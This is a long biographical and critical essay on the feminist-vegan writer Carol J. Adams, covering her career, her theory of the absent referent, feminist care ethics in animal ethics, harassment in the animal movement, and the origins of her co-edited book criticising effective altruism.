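# Carol J. Adams: feminist-vegan writer and critic of effective altruism

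## Carol J. Adams's life and career outside the university

Carol J. Adams (born 1951) is an American writer and activist whose best-known book, *The Sexual Politics of Meat* (1990), links eating animals to the domination of women. She has written or edited many other books, on subjects from domestic violence to Jane Austen, as an independent scholar without a professor's salary. In 2023 she co-edited *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a collection of essays against effective altruism, with the philosophers Alice Crary and Lori Gruen.

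Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money or time does the most good. A follower with $1,000 to give to animals would choose the organisation they expect to prevent the most suffering per dollar. The movement draws heavily on utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. It also relies on impartiality, giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them and however near they are to you. Adams came to disagree with these ideas through her time at a divinity school and a small rural charity.

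Most of what is known about Adams's career outside the university comes from Adams herself. Her website lists more than a dozen interviews, and she recounts the same few scenes across her interviews, sometimes half a century after the event. Her repeating a story does not corroborate it, but the versions can be compared for dates and details. Outside sources more often confirm that the institutions she worked for existed than what she did there.

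### From Forestville to Yale

Adams grew up in Forestville, a village of about 900 people in Chautauqua County, at the western end of New York State. Her mother was a feminist and civil rights activist. Her father, a lawyer, took part in one of the first lawsuits over the pollution of Lake Erie. The family kept cats, dogs and horses, and Adams has often described riding as a freedom that girls of the early 1960s rarely had. In a podcast episode titled *The Sexual Politics of Meat*, she told the advocacy group Population Balance about friends who vaulted onto horses from behind and switched horses mid-canter. This was years before Title IX, the 1972 federal law against sex discrimination in education, opened school sports to girls.

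Adams studied English and history at the University of Rochester, where she attended her first women's liberation meeting as a sophomore and joined the campaign that brought women's studies courses to the university. She dates her activism for abortion rights to 1970. After receiving her BA in 1972, she enrolled at Yale Divinity School. In her first year there, she belonged to the New Haven Women's Liberation Center, whose members discussed how private habits reflect political arrangements. She earned a Master of Divinity, the usual degree for ministers, in 1976.

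Adams traces the start of her life's work to an event at the end of that year, in 1973. She recalls in *How did I come up with the ideas in The Sexual Politics of Meat?* that she was unpacking at home when a neighbour pounded on the door and told her that someone had shot her horse. She ran to the back pasture and found Jimmy, the pony she and her sisters had owned since she was eleven, dead. That evening she bit into a hamburger and stopped because she was mourning one dead animal while eating another.

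Short accounts of the pony's death make its cause sound more certain than it is. Adams told Jessica Scott-Reid, for the Unbound Project's *A pioneer of animal advocacy & trailblazer in women's rights*, that two teenagers had been target shooting in the woods and, she believes, hit him by accident. In the longer account she gave Population Balance, the young people denied having shot him, and the pony, who was 24, may have had a heart attack at the noise. The lesson she drew does not depend on how he died. She wrote that she could find "no ethical defense for a favoritism" that spared an animal she had known and excluded a cow she had not. Her reasoning is close to impartiality as effective altruists understand it, because an animal's moral standing does not depend on whether she knew it. But it began with grief for one pony, and she has never treated that grief as something to be reasoned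 away.

Adams gave up meat more than a year after the hamburger, though retellings tend to merge the two events. In *Why I Became a Vegetarian*, she dates the hamburger to 1973 and quotes the literary scholar Susan Fraiman, who noted that another year passed before Adams gave up meat. Her other accounts put the change in the fall of 1974, about a month before an idea that she dates to that October, so September 1974 is the likeliest month. She became vegan, giving up eggs and dairy as well, later still. Fraiman's interest in the story was partly historical. She argued that scholars of animal studies had given their field a masculine founding myth, in which the philosopher Jacques Derrida stands naked before his cat, and she offered the story of Adams and the dead pony as another beginning.

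### Boston, Mary Daly and an abandoned book

In 1974 Adams moved to the Boston area, chiefly to study with Mary Daly (1928–2010), a radical feminist philosopher and theologian who taught at Boston College. She found housemates through the bulletin board of the Cambridge Women's Center, where she looked for feminist households that wanted vegetarians. She also took a course on the history of women and American religion, and one at Harvard Divinity School on the theory of women's history. She read the manuscripts of Agnes Ryan, an early twentieth-century feminist and vegetarian, in the Schlesinger Library at Radcliffe College.

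Adams began to see a pattern in her reading. Several nineteenth-century feminists had been vegetarians, and in novels by women, heroines who broke with a man sometimes gave up meat too. One October day, while walking towards Harvard Square, she concluded that male dominance and meat eating were connected. She told the journalist Jill Filipovic, in *I think people are afraid to learn about what is happening to animals*, that this happened on Massachusetts Avenue, between a food store and the Harvard Coop. *More than just meat*, the Harvard Gazette's report on a lecture she gave at Harvard in 2010, places it on Oxford Street and says she was thinking about a chapter of Marge Piercy's novel *Small Changes* in which a battered wife flees her husband and swears off meat. Both accounts give the same month and year, and both describe Adams's feeling that she had left the ground.

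Daly let her pursue the idea in a class paper titled "The Oedible Complex". Adams has recalled that they criticized each other and that Daly, at least at first, usually had the last word. Nearly forty years later, in *Finding necrophilia in meat eating*, Adams (2012) traced how Daly's own views on feminism and vegetarianism had changed. The theologian Mary E. Hunt (2022) also described Adams's year in Boston in a review of the 25th-anniversary edition of *The Sexual Politics of Meat*. Hunt wrote that Adams took Daly's classes and led feminist tours of Mount Auburn Cemetery, where she read from Mary Baker Eddy's *Science and Health* at Eddy's grave and handed out chocolates at the grave of the cookery writer Fannie Farmer.

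An anthology printed the paper, and a small press asked for a book. Adams interviewed more than forty vegetarian feminists around Boston and wrote a draft. An edition of the women's health manual *Our Bodies, Ourselves* listed the book as forthcoming. In 1976 she withdrew the book because she had found a connection but could not explain it, and she thought she would get only one chance to make the claim. When friends warned that somebody else might publish first, she said that would be fine.

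### Dunkirk: a hotline, a housing fight and a state commission

Adams moved back near her hometown of Forestville and, from the late 1970s until 1987, was executive director of the Chautauqua County Rural Ministry in Dunkirk, a small city on Lake Erie a few miles away. *After The Sexual Politics of Meat*, a 2015 interview in the Christian magazine Geez, describes the ministry as an interfaith agency that provided for basic needs. The ministry was still operating in Dunkirk in 2021, at a newer address, according to *Agency's move does not detour mission*, a report on donated Christmas gifts in the local paper, The Observer.

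With her husband, the minister Bruce Buchanan, Adams started a hotline for battered women. According to the Unbound Project profile, they also started a soup kitchen and a second-hand store, and her mother shared in the work. The couple campaigned for low- and moderate-income housing, despite opposition to minority tenants. In *What Came Before The Sexual Politics of Meat*, a long essay on these years, Adams (2012) wrote that members of Buchanan's congregation then sent him inflammatory letters, and callers to a local radio programme, *What's Your Opinion*, talked about her on air. One day the misinformation made her so angry that she rang the station and corrected it. She has also written about considering how far to press the campaign once it began to look dangerous.

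Adams's work on domestic violence led to a state appointment. She chaired the housing committee of the New York Governor's Commission on Domestic Violence from 1984 to 1987, according to the biographical note in Geez. The commission's forerunner was apparently the Governor's Task Force on Domestic Violence (1982), since Karen Burstein co-chaired both. In September 1981 the task force made stable funding for shelters and other services its first priority. Its 1982 list of thirty members does not include Adams, whose stated term on the commission began in 1984. *Battered Women and Criminal Justice* (1987), by the Committee on Domestic Violence and Incarcerated Women, records that the commission helped sponsor a hearing inside Bedford Hills prison in September 1985. Twelve women testified, most of them convicted of killing the men who had beaten them. Burstein told the hearing that economic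 dependence on the batterer made escape very hard. A commission on domestic violence would need a housing committee for the same reason, since a woman with nowhere else to live may return to her batterer.

Adams drew on calls to the hotline in her writing. The *Dallas Morning News* reported in January 1990 that many callers had spoken of feeling "like a piece of meat". Some said their husbands had beaten them for serving dinner without meat, and others that a husband had killed the family pet, with the implied threat that the wife could be next. The beatings over meatless dinners appear in *The Sexual Politics of Meat*, and the killing of pets became the subject of "Woman-Battering and Harm to Animals", which the biography on Adams's website calls one of the earliest articles to theorise why batterers harm animals. The calls are good evidence that some men beat their wives over meatless dinners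 and that some killed pets to frighten them. They cannot show how common either was, because everyone who called was already in trouble.

Adams also wrote for pastoral caregivers, whom a frightened parishioner might approach first. *Woman-Battering*, from the mid-1990s, is part of a series of handbooks on pastoral care. She and Marie Fortune edited a Christian sourcebook on violence against women and children, and in 2007 the FaithTrust Institute published her training manual for clergy, which is built around case studies. These books draw on her years in Dunkirk more directly than her writing about animals does. Adams says her activism there improved all her writing, and she told the Unbound Project that it taught her to "recognize overlapping oppressions".

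Adams found an agent for a new manuscript in the mid-1980s, but the large New York publishers rejected it.

### Dallas and the work of an independent scholar

In 1987 the family moved to Dallas, where Buchanan would work with homeless people and Adams would finish the manuscript. On the drive she read a study of women's writing by the critic Margaret Homans and took from it the term "absent referent". Adams applied the term to the living animal who disappears behind the word "meat", and found in it the explanation she had lacked in 1976.

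Adams still needed money to finish the book, and in 1988 she received a grant from the Culture & Animals Foundation, which the philosopher Tom Regan ran with his wife Nancy. The foundation confirms the award. In its *Meet an Advisory Board Member*, Adams recalls spending the grant on a trip to Austin to read a rare book, Joseph Ritson's 1802 essay on abstaining from animal food. She had read about a quarter of it by closing time and could not stay a second day, so she splurged on a microfilm copy and later printed it in a Dallas library at 25 cents a page. The foundation had also asked an outside philosopher, Melinda Vadas, to assess a chapter. Vadas wrote to Adams directly, and the two corresponded for years. *The Sexual Politics of Meat* appeared at the end of 1989, fifteen years after the walk in Cambridge.

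From then on Adams lectured by invitation. By 2010 she had given her slide show, a commentary on advertisements that sexualise animals or present women as meat, at more than fifty colleges. A Harvard Gazette reporter who attended that year's lecture described an awkward exchange. A member of the audience suggested that statistics would strengthen her argument. "I hate statistics," Adams replied, adding that she did not care how many times a woman-hating advertisement appeared, only that it did. Another listener objected that she had treated the questioner unfairly. Her distrust of counting was already plain thirteen years before the book on effective altruism, and it weakened her case with an audience that wanted to know how typical her examples were.

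In Dallas she also volunteered at The Stewpot, the day centre for homeless people that Buchanan ran. Animal activists are often asked, usually in anger, what they are doing about the homeless, and this work gave her an answer. In a 2015 Countercurrents interview, *The Sexual Politics of Meat: 25 Years Later*, she joked that her animal activism had made more people care about the homeless than anything else. In her essay on the Dunkirk years, she introduced the phrase "retrograde humanism" for the attitude behind the question, the insistence that human problems must come first. She replies that the choice between helping people and helping animals is false, because meat production itself contributes to hunger and environmental damage. This answers the charge of neglecting people, but it does not settle how someone with one free evening a week should spend it, which is the kind of question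 effective altruists put at the centre of ethics.

Besides her theoretical work, Adams has written many practical and religious books. The practical ones include *Living Among Meat Eaters*, a guide to vegan life that covers dinners with hostile relatives, and two books written with Patti Breitman and the dietitian Virginia Messina for older vegans and those who care for them. Adams's advice is pastoral in tone. She suggests seeing meat eaters as "blocked vegans" whose objections reveal what is holding them back, and when she cooks for guests she does not announce that the meal is vegan. The religious books include *Prayers for Animals* and prayers for children whose pets are sick or have died. Hunt traces them to Adams's "ministerial instincts", and reports that she has asked what would change if Christians pictured God as a brooding hen instead of a lord or king.

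Adams spent much of the 2000s caring for three elderly people, and she came to think that many people refuse to learn how farms treat animals because they fear the sorrow would overwhelm them. She told Filipovic that grief is "a reminder of why I care" and that it can move people to act. She bases this claim about people's motives on her own experience and years of conversation with readers and audiences, and has not formally tested it.

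Adams has been recognized mostly by the animal movement, which elected her to its US Hall of Fame in 2011 even as she was becoming a critic of sexual harassment within it. In 2018 the Culture & Animals Foundation chose her to give its first Tom Regan Memorial Lecture, and she later joined its advisory board. She has kept working into her seventies. *The Sexual Politics of Meat* is now in a 35th-anniversary edition, with its subtitle changed from "feminist-vegetarian" to "feminist-vegan" because, she says, readers had come to associate "vegetarian" with milk and eggs. WATER, the feminist religious alliance that Hunt co-directs, has described Adams as working on a memoir of her mother. In April 2025 she returned to the subject of her Yale degree in an Audible podcast, *Interview with Carol J. Adams* (2025), where she talked about Christianity, feminism and veganism and recommended feminist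 theologians to listeners.

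## The main books and the work with Josephine Donovan and Lori Gruen

*The Sexual Politics of Meat* sets out the link between feminism and vegetarianism that Adams could not explain in 1976. It starts from the claim that Western men prove their manhood by eating meat. People treat beef as a man's food and vegetables as a woman's, so a man who orders a salad invites doubts about his manhood. Adams told Filipovic that whole cultures had been considered "virile" because they ate a lot of meat, and she ties this to racist colonial attitudes.

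Adams connects the treatment of animals with the treatment of women through the term she took from Margaret Homans on the drive to Dallas. The custom of thinking meat manly does not make this connection by itself, since men might think steak manly for no deeper reason than they think pick-up trucks manly.

### The absent referent

A referent is the thing a word stands for. Adams uses "absent referent" for the living being who disappears, in body and in language, when someone turns it into "meat" or an image. In *The Absent Referent*, a page on her website that quotes the book's definition, she lists three ways this happens to animals. The animal is absent literally, because it is dead. It is absent by definition, because the people who eat it rename it, so that a calf becomes veal and a young sheep's leg becomes "leg of lamb", as though lamb were a substance. And it is absent as a metaphor,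 when its death is used to describe someone else's experience. Adams's main example is a woman who says that an assault left her feeling like a piece of meat. Meat feels nothing, so the phrase is a metaphor, and people understand it without thinking of the animal.

The chapter that develops the idea, "The Rape of Animals, the Butchering of Women", also appeared in Italian as *Lo stupro degli animali, la macellazione delle donne*. Much of its evidence consists of small details of language. For example, the first edition of the *American Heritage Dictionary* (1969) illustrated the word "lamb" with a carcass divided into chops, loins and shanks; the third edition corrected this. In an interview with Animal Charity Evaluators, a charity founded in 2012 that ranks animal organisations by estimated effectiveness, Adams recommended, as a remedy, saying "a chicken's wings" instead of "chicken wings".

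Women can become absent referents too. Adams argues that when environmental writers of the early 1970s condemned the "rape" of the Earth, they drew on what happens to women without saying anything about women. Her own phrase "the rape of animals" does the same, and she asks whether that is fair. She thinks some words, such as "Holocaust", belong too closely to one group's suffering for others to borrow, and she grants that rape has a different social context for women than for animals. She mostly defends herself by charging that feminists borrow the language of butchery while ignoring the animals, which doesn't settle whether her own phrase is fair. She allows that a comparison can do justice to both sides, as when Dick Gregory, the civil rights activist and vegetarian, likened the ghetto to the slaughterhouse to condemn both.

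Adams describes how a living being disappears through a cycle of objectification, fragmentation and consumption. Objectification lets a person see another being as a thing and so treat it as one. The meat industry's vocabulary contributes to this by describing an animal as a unit of production or a machine for converting feed. Fragmentation happens on the slaughterhouse line, where workers remove part of the animal's body at each station. At consumption, the eater encounters only a seasoned product with a new name. Because slaughterhouses are out of sight, people tend to forget that the animal was cut up. Adams finds the same gap in the Greek myth in which Zeus pursues Metis, makes her pregnant and swallows her, since the story never explains how he could swallow her in one mouthful.

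For women, the cycle happens mostly in pictures. An advertisement treats a woman as an object and crops her to her legs or breasts, and viewers consume the image. The Harvard Gazette described an example from Adams's 2010 lecture, an Arby's close-up of a woman crossing her arms in front of two hamburger buns arranged like a bra. Adams acknowledges that men very rarely eat women, while everyone consumes pictures of them. The parallel therefore depends on how well the word "consume" covers both the literal eating of animals and the figurative consumption of women.

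### Ursula Hamdress

Adams's most detailed example is a photograph of a pig from *Playboar*, a magazine that called itself the pig farmer's *Playboy*. The activist Jim Mason found it hanging as a pin-up at the Iowa State Fair. The pig, whose name puns on the actress Ursula Andress, lies back in a large armchair in bikini briefs, with her eyes closed and her head against embroidered lace. A drink with a twist of lemon is on a side table. One trotter rests between her thighs, and Adams takes her to be masturbating.

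The joke depends on an absent woman, whose pose viewers know from men's magazines and from painting. Adams told WATER that the picture follows Titian's Venus. The woman is thus an absent referent. The real pig is missing as well. *Playboar* was aimed at people who raise pigs for slaughter, and the picture shows them a pig who lounges and beckons instead of one who would try to get away. Adams asks whether this pig is inviting the viewer to rape her or to eat her. The pose blurs the two, so the animal seems to consent to her death as a pin-up seems to consent to sex. A steakhouse advertisement that divides a woman's body into cuts of meat reverses the roles by showing the woman and leaving out the dead animal.

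This reading explains well what the joke takes for granted, but it cannot establish how the picture affects anyone. *Playboar* was a parody, and some of its readers may have been laughing at *Playboy*. Adams showed the picture at a Princeton conference in 1987, in the same month that three women were found chained in Gary Heidnik's basement in Philadelphia, with parts of another woman's body in his kitchen. She goes beyond interpreting the joke and sees a link between the pig and Heidnik's victims in a culture that overlays images of sexual violence with images of dismemberment. But the shared month is a coincidence, and one murderer's crimes are little evidence of what ordinary viewers take from a pin-up.

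### Feminized protein and *The Pornography of Meat*

Milk and eggs fit the concept of the absent referent less well, because the animal is still alive. Adams coined the term "feminized protein" for them, meaning protein that farmers take from the reproductive systems of female animals. A dairy cow gives milk because the farmer has made her pregnant, and the farmer then removes the calf, who would otherwise drink it. The book's argument was therefore vegan from the start, although its original subtitle said "vegetarian". Adams told Filipovic that in the 1980s "complete vegetarian" meant what "vegan" means now. Bloomsbury's 35th-anniversary edition, published in December 2024, uses "vegan" in its subtitle.

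In *The Unhappy Marriage of Feminism and Veganism*, a student paper from the University of St Andrews, Luke Ryan objects to arguments of this kind. The egg industry suffocates or grinds up male chicks on their first day, and dairy farming sends male calves to slaughter within months. If the complaint is that farms treat females worse than males, Ryan points out, farmers could meet it by treating males worse. The term "feminized protein" describes a real practice that many people know little about, but the case against it has to rest on the harm to animals of either sex.

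*The Pornography of Meat* (2004) began with photographs of menus, billboards and packaging. Adams received them from readers of the first book, whom she called "grassroots sociologists". The artist Susan Kae Grant suggested turning the images into a slide show, which later became the book. In his review, Mark Rappolt singled out the Turkey Hooker, a tool for lifting a roast bird from the pan, whose packaging showed a large-breasted cartoon turkey in stiletto heels. In 2010 an episode of *Law & Order: SVU* featured a fictional version of the slide show.

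The 2020 revised edition has about 340 images and pays more attention to race. It covers advertisements that pair white men with white milk, others that dress women of colour in animal prints, and images of animals who seem to ask people to eat them. The two editions have nearly the same cover picture, a hamburger with legs in fishnet stockings. One comes from a 1980s mural in Manhattan and the other from a 2019 chalk sign. Adams finds the improvised chalk sign telling because it suggests that the motif does not depend on large food companies.

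A collection like this is good evidence that the motif exists and has lasted for decades. It cannot show how common the motif is, because readers who knew the theory sent in pictures that fitted it and not ones that didn't. Nor can it show that such images are multiplying, as Adams believes, since she also has more correspondents than before. To find out, someone would have to take every meat advertisement from a fixed set of magazines and have people unfamiliar with the theory sort them.

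The book's readings of novels and history have similar limits. Adams notes that the creature in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* lives on acorns and berries, which is good evidence that Shelley linked a plant diet with gentleness. She also reports that historians of the suffrage movement left out a speech against eating animals given at a 1907 convention, and a single document is enough to prove that omission. But a list of vegetarian feminists, however long, cannot show that feminism leads people away from meat unless someone also counts the feminists who ate it.

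Another difficulty is how Adams handles new evidence. She told Filipovic that she asks whether a new development illustrates, extends or complicates her theory, but she did not mention that it might count against the theory. In her 2010 article *Why Feminist-Vegan Now?*, she explained the spread of sexualised meat images as an attempt to restore manhood and meat eating. That may be right, but if the images had become less common, she could have called that progress, so either outcome would have fitted her theory.

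### A survey of British men

The claim about manhood is easier to test. In a scoping review, *Masculinity, Meat, and Veg\*nism*, Velzeboer, Li and colleagues (2024) reported that men have historically eaten more meat than women and show less intention of cutting down. Hankins, Couture and colleagues (2025) tested the more useful question of whether men who care most about being manly eat more meat than other men. For *Macho meals?*, in the *Journal of Environmental Psychology*, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,072 men in the United Kingdom online about their diet, their attachment to meat and dairy, and their agreement with traditional masculine norms. Men who agreed more strongly with those norms ate more red meat and poultry, felt more attached to meat and dairy, and more often saw meat as masculine and vegetarianism as a threat.

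The researchers measured six norms, which the University of Bath lists as avoidance of femininity, restricted emotion, aggression, achievement status, self-reliance and attitudes toward sex. The strongest predictors of attachment to meat were avoidance of femininity and achievement status, the latter being the belief that a man should provide for his family. The result for femininity is close to what Adams wrote in 1990 about men who fear the label "sissy". Her larger theory links meat to violence and sexual domination, which would lead one to expect aggression and attitudes toward sex to stand out as well, but they did not. Campos and colleagues (2020) had earlier found that acceptance of violence and a "playboy" attitude to sex were unrelated to how much meat Portuguese men ate.

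The researchers then held five online focus groups with 22 of the men, chosen for their strong attachment to meat. According to Faunalytics' *Macho Meals*, a summary for animal advocates, most denied that being a man affected what they ate, but some then described pressure to order steak in front of "alpha males". In the full sample, 70% said taste made it hard to eat fewer animal products, 42% said price and 27% said convenience. Adams could answer that people rarely notice the customs they live by, and the focus groups give her some support. But a survey taken at one moment cannot show that masculine norms cause men to eat meat, since age or upbringing might shape both. ProVeg International, which promotes plant-based eating, funded the study.

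None of this is evidence for or against Adams's idea of the absent referent. To test it, researchers would have to vary the words or pictures and see what people choose, for instance by offering some diners "chicken wings" and others "a chicken's wings".

### Objections from feminists and vegans

In *Sex, Work, Meat*, Carrie Hamilton (2016) argues that Adams never substantiates the book's central comparison between violence against women and violence against animals, and that Adams's hostility to pornography and prostitution silences sex workers. Hamilton adds that scholars in animal studies cite Adams as the model vegan feminist but rarely mention this side of her work. Hamilton prefers the approach of Mirha-Soleil Ross, an artist and activist who defends animals while insisting that sex workers make their own choices. According to Ryan's summary of the article, Hamilton also argues that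 the comparison trivialises what happens to animals, because a suggestive photograph is nothing like a slaughter line.

Adams answers part of this elsewhere, though not in reply to Hamilton. She told Filipovic that women and animals suffer "interrelated yet not equivalent oppressions", and she had already warned in the original chapter that rape and butchery have different contexts. The point about sex workers is harder to answer. The chapter quotes Linda Lovelace, whose memoir *Ordeal* describes being forced into pornography, but her testimony cannot stand in for that of people who say they chose the work.

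Ryan's own criticism is from a vegan standpoint. He argues that by calling the system that harms animals "patriarchy", Adams makes their suffering an extension of women's. He also says that she overlooks what women gain from eating animals. That is not quite fair, since her chapter states that women eat meat, work in slaughterhouses and benefit from the arrangement. But he is right that a feminist can reject the link between the two oppressions without considering whether it is wrong to kill a pig. Adams addressed what people owe to animals themselves mainly in her work with Josephine Donovan.

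### The care tradition

By the end of the 1980s, two theories dominated the philosophy of animals. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, held that equal suffering counts equally, whatever the species. Tom Regan, whose foundation had paid for Adams's trip to Austin, held that any animal with desires and a welfare of its own has rights that nobody may override for the general good. Donovan, a feminist literary scholar, objected that both theories put reason or calculation above feeling and consider the individual apart from its circumstances. She and Adams instead proposed feminist care ethics, which starts from relationships, attention and responsibility to particular individuals rather than from general rules or total welfare.

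Adams told Filipovic about calves who arrive at auction so young that the umbilical cord is still attached, and the case shows how the approaches differ. Singer would ask how much such a calf suffers and whether anything outweighs that suffering. Regan would ask whether the calf is the kind of being that has rights. A care theorist begins by watching the calf and the cow who has lost it, and treats their behaviour as communication that calls for an answer. Adams takes her model of attention from the French philosopher Simone Weil, who wrote that our neighbour needs us to ask, "What are you going through?", and Adams includes animals among our neighbours.

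The complaint fits Singer better than Regan. A utilitarian adds up the welfare of many animals and may accept a loss to one for the sake of the rest. Regan built his theory to rule that out. But he leaves aside the animal's particular character and history, because in his theory a calf has rights only through features it shares with every other calf. Deborah Slicer, a contributor to the 2007 collection Adams and Donovan edited, made the related point that both men give animals moral status for being like humans and say little about differences.

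Care theorists insist on politics because attention to one calf could end in private kindness, such as a home for that calf and no change at the dairy. In *Caring for Animals* (2017), Donovan wrote that care must attend to both the suffering individual and the political and economic systems behind the suffering. The calf is at the auction because the dairy had no use for it once its mother was giving milk. Adams and Donovan's *The Feminist Care Tradition in Animal Ethics* (2007) likewise collects essays calling for an ethic that is "political and activist in orientation".

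In a critical review of that collection, David Sztybel welcomed its attention to unique individuals but saw problems in simply relying on emotion. People feel more for a puppy than for a hen, and most feel nothing for a fish. Adams holds that emotion and theory are compatible, and does not ask anyone to rely on feeling alone. She thinks philosophers distrust emotion partly because their culture treats it as feminine. Her own turn away from meat came from both grief for her pony and an argument that consistency required extending her concern to cows.

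### The anthologies and ecofeminism

The care tradition grew through edited books. *Animals and Women* (1995), which Adams and Donovan edited, includes Adams's essay on batterers who harm pets. *Beyond Animal Rights* followed in 1996 and brought care ethics into the philosophical debate about animals. *The Feminist Care Tradition in Animal Ethics* reprinted seven essays from that book and added nine articles, most of them written in response to it. It opens with Adams's essay "The War on Compassion" and includes a 1985 article by the ecofeminist Marti Kheel, so it covers two decades of the argument.

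Adams and the philosopher Lori Gruen published the next collection, *Ecofeminism*, in 2014 and expanded it in 2022. The title refers to the view that the domination of women and the domination of nature support each other. The expanded edition includes essays by Donovan on dialogue with animals, Sunaura Taylor on disability and care, and Gruen on grief. In the early 1990s, some feminists had called ecofeminism essentialist, meaning that it treated women as naturally closer to nature. Adams replied in the Filipovic interview that critics had confused ecofeminism's analysis with the culture it analysed, which was already full of such stereotypes. Ryan, however, finds passages in *The Sexual Politics of Meat* that report early feminists' belief in women's natural gentleness without questioning it.

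Ecofeminism also makes factual claims about the environment, and Adams is not always careful with them. She told Filipovic that cattle and sheep emit a third of global greenhouse gases, but the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's 2023 estimate for all livestock is about 12 per cent. Her environmental case against meat is still strong at the lower figure.

Gruen's main addition to care ethics is "entangled empathy", the subject of her 2015 book of the same name. She starts from the fact that people already have relationships with animals, including the ones they eat, and asks how to make those relationships better. Her kind of empathy combines feeling with thought. A person tries to understand a situation from the animal's point of view, then uses what is known about the species and that individual to check whether they are projecting. For example, a visitor can mistake a chimpanzee's bared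 teeth for a smile, while someone who knows chimpanzees can recognize fear.

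## How Adams came to co-edit a book against effective altruism

The plan for *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* came out of conversations at an animal law and policy summit in Miami in February 2020. In *Letter to a Young Philosopher*, a talk she gave that June, Crary (2020) recalled that sanctuary managers, vegan educators and charity directors found there that they shared a grievance. Donors who followed EA had stopped funding some of them, and the threat of losing money had pushed others into programmes that did not fit their missions. One person suggested a book, and another suggested writing it as letters to an effective altruist. In *Don't Become an Effective Altruist*, her summary of the talk, Crary explained that she addressed her letter to a philosophy graduate student considering work at an EA organisation.

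The editors tell a similar story in the book. According to EcoLit Books' *Book Review*, they describe a 2020 conference where activists and scholars compared the damage they had seen. Sanctuaries had lost funding because donors considered feeding and housing rescued animals an "ineffective" form of advocacy, and community activists and food justice groups had lost money too. The two accounts are not independent, since Crary contributed to both, but she gave hers only four months after the summit. The Miami summit also took place nearly three years before FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange and one of EA's biggest funders, went bankrupt in November 2022, so FTX's collapse could not have prompted the book.

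How Adams joined is less certain. Crary names nobody from the summit and credits the idea to "someone in the group". Judging by who had worked with whom, Gruen is the most likely link, because she had already edited *Ecofeminism* with Adams and was working with Crary. The *Interviews and public events* page on Crary's website lists a joint podcast interview in July 2022 connected with *Animal Crisis*, which Crary and Gruen wrote together.

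### Ratings and money

ACE brought EA's way of choosing charities to animal advocacy. Its researchers point out that for every dog or cat that shelters worldwide put down, people kill 3,400 farmed animals, yet donors give only a small fraction of their money to groups that help farmed animals. A donor who accepts impartiality has reason to move money from a dog shelter to a campaign for hens. The same reasoning counts against farm sanctuaries. Keeping one rescued goat for life can cost tens of thousands of dollars, while a campaign that persuades a supermarket to stop buying eggs from caged hens could affect a great many birds.

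Crary's *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021) examined the nine organisations to which ACE gave its two highest ratings in 2019, at least eight of which worked on farmed animals. By her count, six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming, and only two, the Good Food Institute and the Brazilian vegetarian society, aimed more at changing the system. ACE had explained that it was more confident in its estimates of the short-term effects of welfare reforms than in those of long-term change. Crary calls such evaluators "king-makers" because donors follow their ratings. She notes that Open Philanthropy, a foundation allied with EA, was recommending hundreds of millions of dollars in grants a year, though that figure covers human causes as well as animals.

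Crary acknowledges that EA brought substantial new money to animal advocacy, so some of the sanctuaries' disappointment may have come from watching other groups grow rather than from losing their own donors. She puts no figure on the losses, but the sanctuaries' financial records from before and after 2012 would help to show which happened. She adds that many advocates kept their objections quiet for fear of alienating funders. That would explain why the complaint came up in casual conversation at a summit, and it makes it hard to estimate how many people shared it.

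By 2018, opinion about effective animal advocacy was already mixed. The movement promised to find and expand practical ways to change how companies and shoppers behave, which the older animal movement had struggled to do. Critics, including some effective altruists, objected to weak research, a preference for easily measured results, a lack of diversity and a fondness for technological solutions from business.

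Adams was on good terms with ACE in these years. The interview in which she recommended saying "a chicken's wings" was part of a series, ACE Interviews, that also featured Peter Singer, a member of the charity's advisory board, and Ethan Brown, the chief executive of the plant-based meat company Beyond Meat. ACE introduced her by announcing that a 25th-anniversary edition of *The Sexual Politics of Meat* would appear that October, which dates the interview to 2015, five years before the Miami summit.

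### Accounts of harassment in the animal movement

ACE and Adams also both worked on sexual harassment in animal organisations when women began to speak about it more openly. Adams told Population Balance that women had been telling her about their experiences for 35 years, ever since *The Sexual Politics of Meat* came out. Most animal activists are women, but she believes many major American groups protected their male leaders, especially white men. Some women signed non-disclosure agreements, and some left the movement.

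By 2018 Adams was writing about the problem in a series of blog posts. She used the phrase "vulnerability of inequality" to describe the position of a new activist, often a young woman, who assumes that she can trust the men she meets in a compassionate movement. She advised women who report harassment to keep a notebook of whom they have told, and groups to reconsider housing all their activists in one rented house to save money. Adams also published guest essays by women who stayed anonymous for their own protection. Nandita Bajaj, who interviewed her for Population Balance, remembered another post, in which Adams called for a boycott of an animal rights conference because an organiser had faced allegations of misogynistic conduct.

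Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) had learned of the harassment through its charity ratings. For its 2017 reviews, it added confidential interviews with people below leadership level at each charity, and employees of charities it was not reviewing also began to call. In a 2018 statement, ACE said the extent of the harassment had surprised it. It had heard repeated allegations against the same individuals and seen signs that several organisations tolerated harassment. It refused to name anyone because it had promised confidentiality and feared for the safety and careers of the people it had interviewed. It also said it had found no cultural problems severe enough to threaten the work of the charities it recommended that year. It referred readers to Adams's blog series for advice on what individuals could do.

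A reader asked whether so few interviews might have missed harassment at a recommended charity. Sofia Davis-Fogel, who conducted the interviews, replied that she had usually spoken to two people per charity. She said she chose them at random, except that she looked for staff with at least a year's experience and tried to include a woman. She accepted that they might not be representative. ACE did not treat their claims as fact, and gave more weight to allegations that independent sources supported.

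ACE selected its interviewees at random, so its interviews are less skewed toward people with complaints than Adams's correspondence, which came from women who had something to report. But ACE interviewed only two people per charity and could easily miss a problem that a third would have described. Adams has heard from many women over several decades, so her evidence better shows how long the problem has lasted. Neither source can be used to calculate a rate of harassment, and readers of the anonymous essays cannot check individual allegations. The anonymity is understandable, since the people accused may control jobs in a small movement.

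In the harassment cases, activists would say that a man was too important to the animals to lose, an argument Adams associates with utilitarian thinking in the movement. Bajaj called this "a very utilitarian argument", and it does weigh a man's usefulness against the harm he does. But a consistent utilitarian would also count the women's suffering and the work lost when they left, and might well conclude that he should go. Crary does not mention harassment in her account of Miami. Adams's concern with harassment helps explain why she distrusted talk of effectiveness, but the documented reason for the book is the dispute over funding.

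### Crary's essay and its argument

Crary turned her letter into *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, which the journal *Radical Philosophy* published in 2021, and her chapter in the book has the same title. The essay starts with what she calls the institutional critique. Evaluators can estimate the effect of a charity's leaflets far more easily than the effect of a decade spent building a coalition against factory farms, so they tend to favour the leaflets, and the political causes of suffering remain in place. Critics call this tendency measurability bias.

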